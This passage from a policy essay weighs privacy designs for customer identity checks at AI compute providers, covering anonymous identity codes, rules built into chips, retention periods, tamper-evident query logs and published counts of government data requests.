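Having only a code would hinder investigators most after an attack, when they would need the customer's name. The bank that issued the certificate could keep the customer's identity on file and reveal it under a court order. An official would then need the bank's records to identify the customer and the provider's records to see what the customer had rented, which would make casual searches difficult.

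Chips might eventually do some of this work themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which engineers have proposed but not deployed, would build rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says such chips could probably detect and block a training run spread across many of them. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant versions exist.

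A chip could limit the size of a training run without collecting the user's name. But if officials could update the chip's rules, they could also use it to block work they disliked for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The danger of reuse would then come from control over the chips rather than from customer records.

| Design | What an official could later reuse | Where it stands | Main cost to enforcement |
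|---|---|---|---|
| Central register | Every file, in one search | In use for company owners | A single target for hackers |
| Records held by providers | Individual files, or whole lists if a judge allows it | In use at banks | Delay, and difficulty spotting split accounts |
| Proof without identity | Codes and chip hours | In use for age checks, not for cloud customers | No name after an attack, unless the issuer keeps it |
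| Rules built into chips | Control over the chips | Proposed | No effect on chips already sold |

Encryption is already widely used, and Lu notes that Amazon has encrypted newly stored files by default since January 2023. But encryption protects a customer's work, not the customer's name or billing records.

### Retention, query logs and published counts

A provider that loses 10,000 customers a year would hold files on about 20,000 former customers under the two-year retention period in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, and about 50,000 under India's five-year period. FinCEN's border order requires businesses to keep records for at least five years after the order's last day, including renewals, so each renewal extends how long they must keep existing records. A compute KYC law could avoid this by starting the retention period at each customer's last use of the service.

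Providers could also destroy their copy of a passport after checking it and keep only the name and the result. But investigators who discovered an attack years later might find no file, and they could not re-examine a passport that turned out to be forged.

A query log records who searched for which customer, when, and on what legal grounds. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the one before, so that deleting an entry leaves a detectable mismatch. Web browsers already rely on public logs with similar protection to detect false website certificates. If a court or watchdog had held such a log for American tax records, it could have seen within days that a single immigration employee was receiving tens of thousands of responses, which instead emerged in a lawsuit. But a log can't show that an official gave a false reason, and it must itself be protected because it reveals whom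 the police are investigating.

Published counts of data requests let outsiders notice growth that no legislature approved, as Google's figures did for police demands for location data. For compute KYC, the useful counts would be requests from each agency and for each purpose. Publishing them would take staff time but otherwise hinder enforcement little, unless a suspect could infer from a small number that a request concerned him. American law addresses this problem by letting companies report national security demands in ranges, the narrowest about a hundred wide. If the threshold covered only a dozen customers, a range that wide would reveal almost nothing, so the agency would do better to publish exact figures after a delay.
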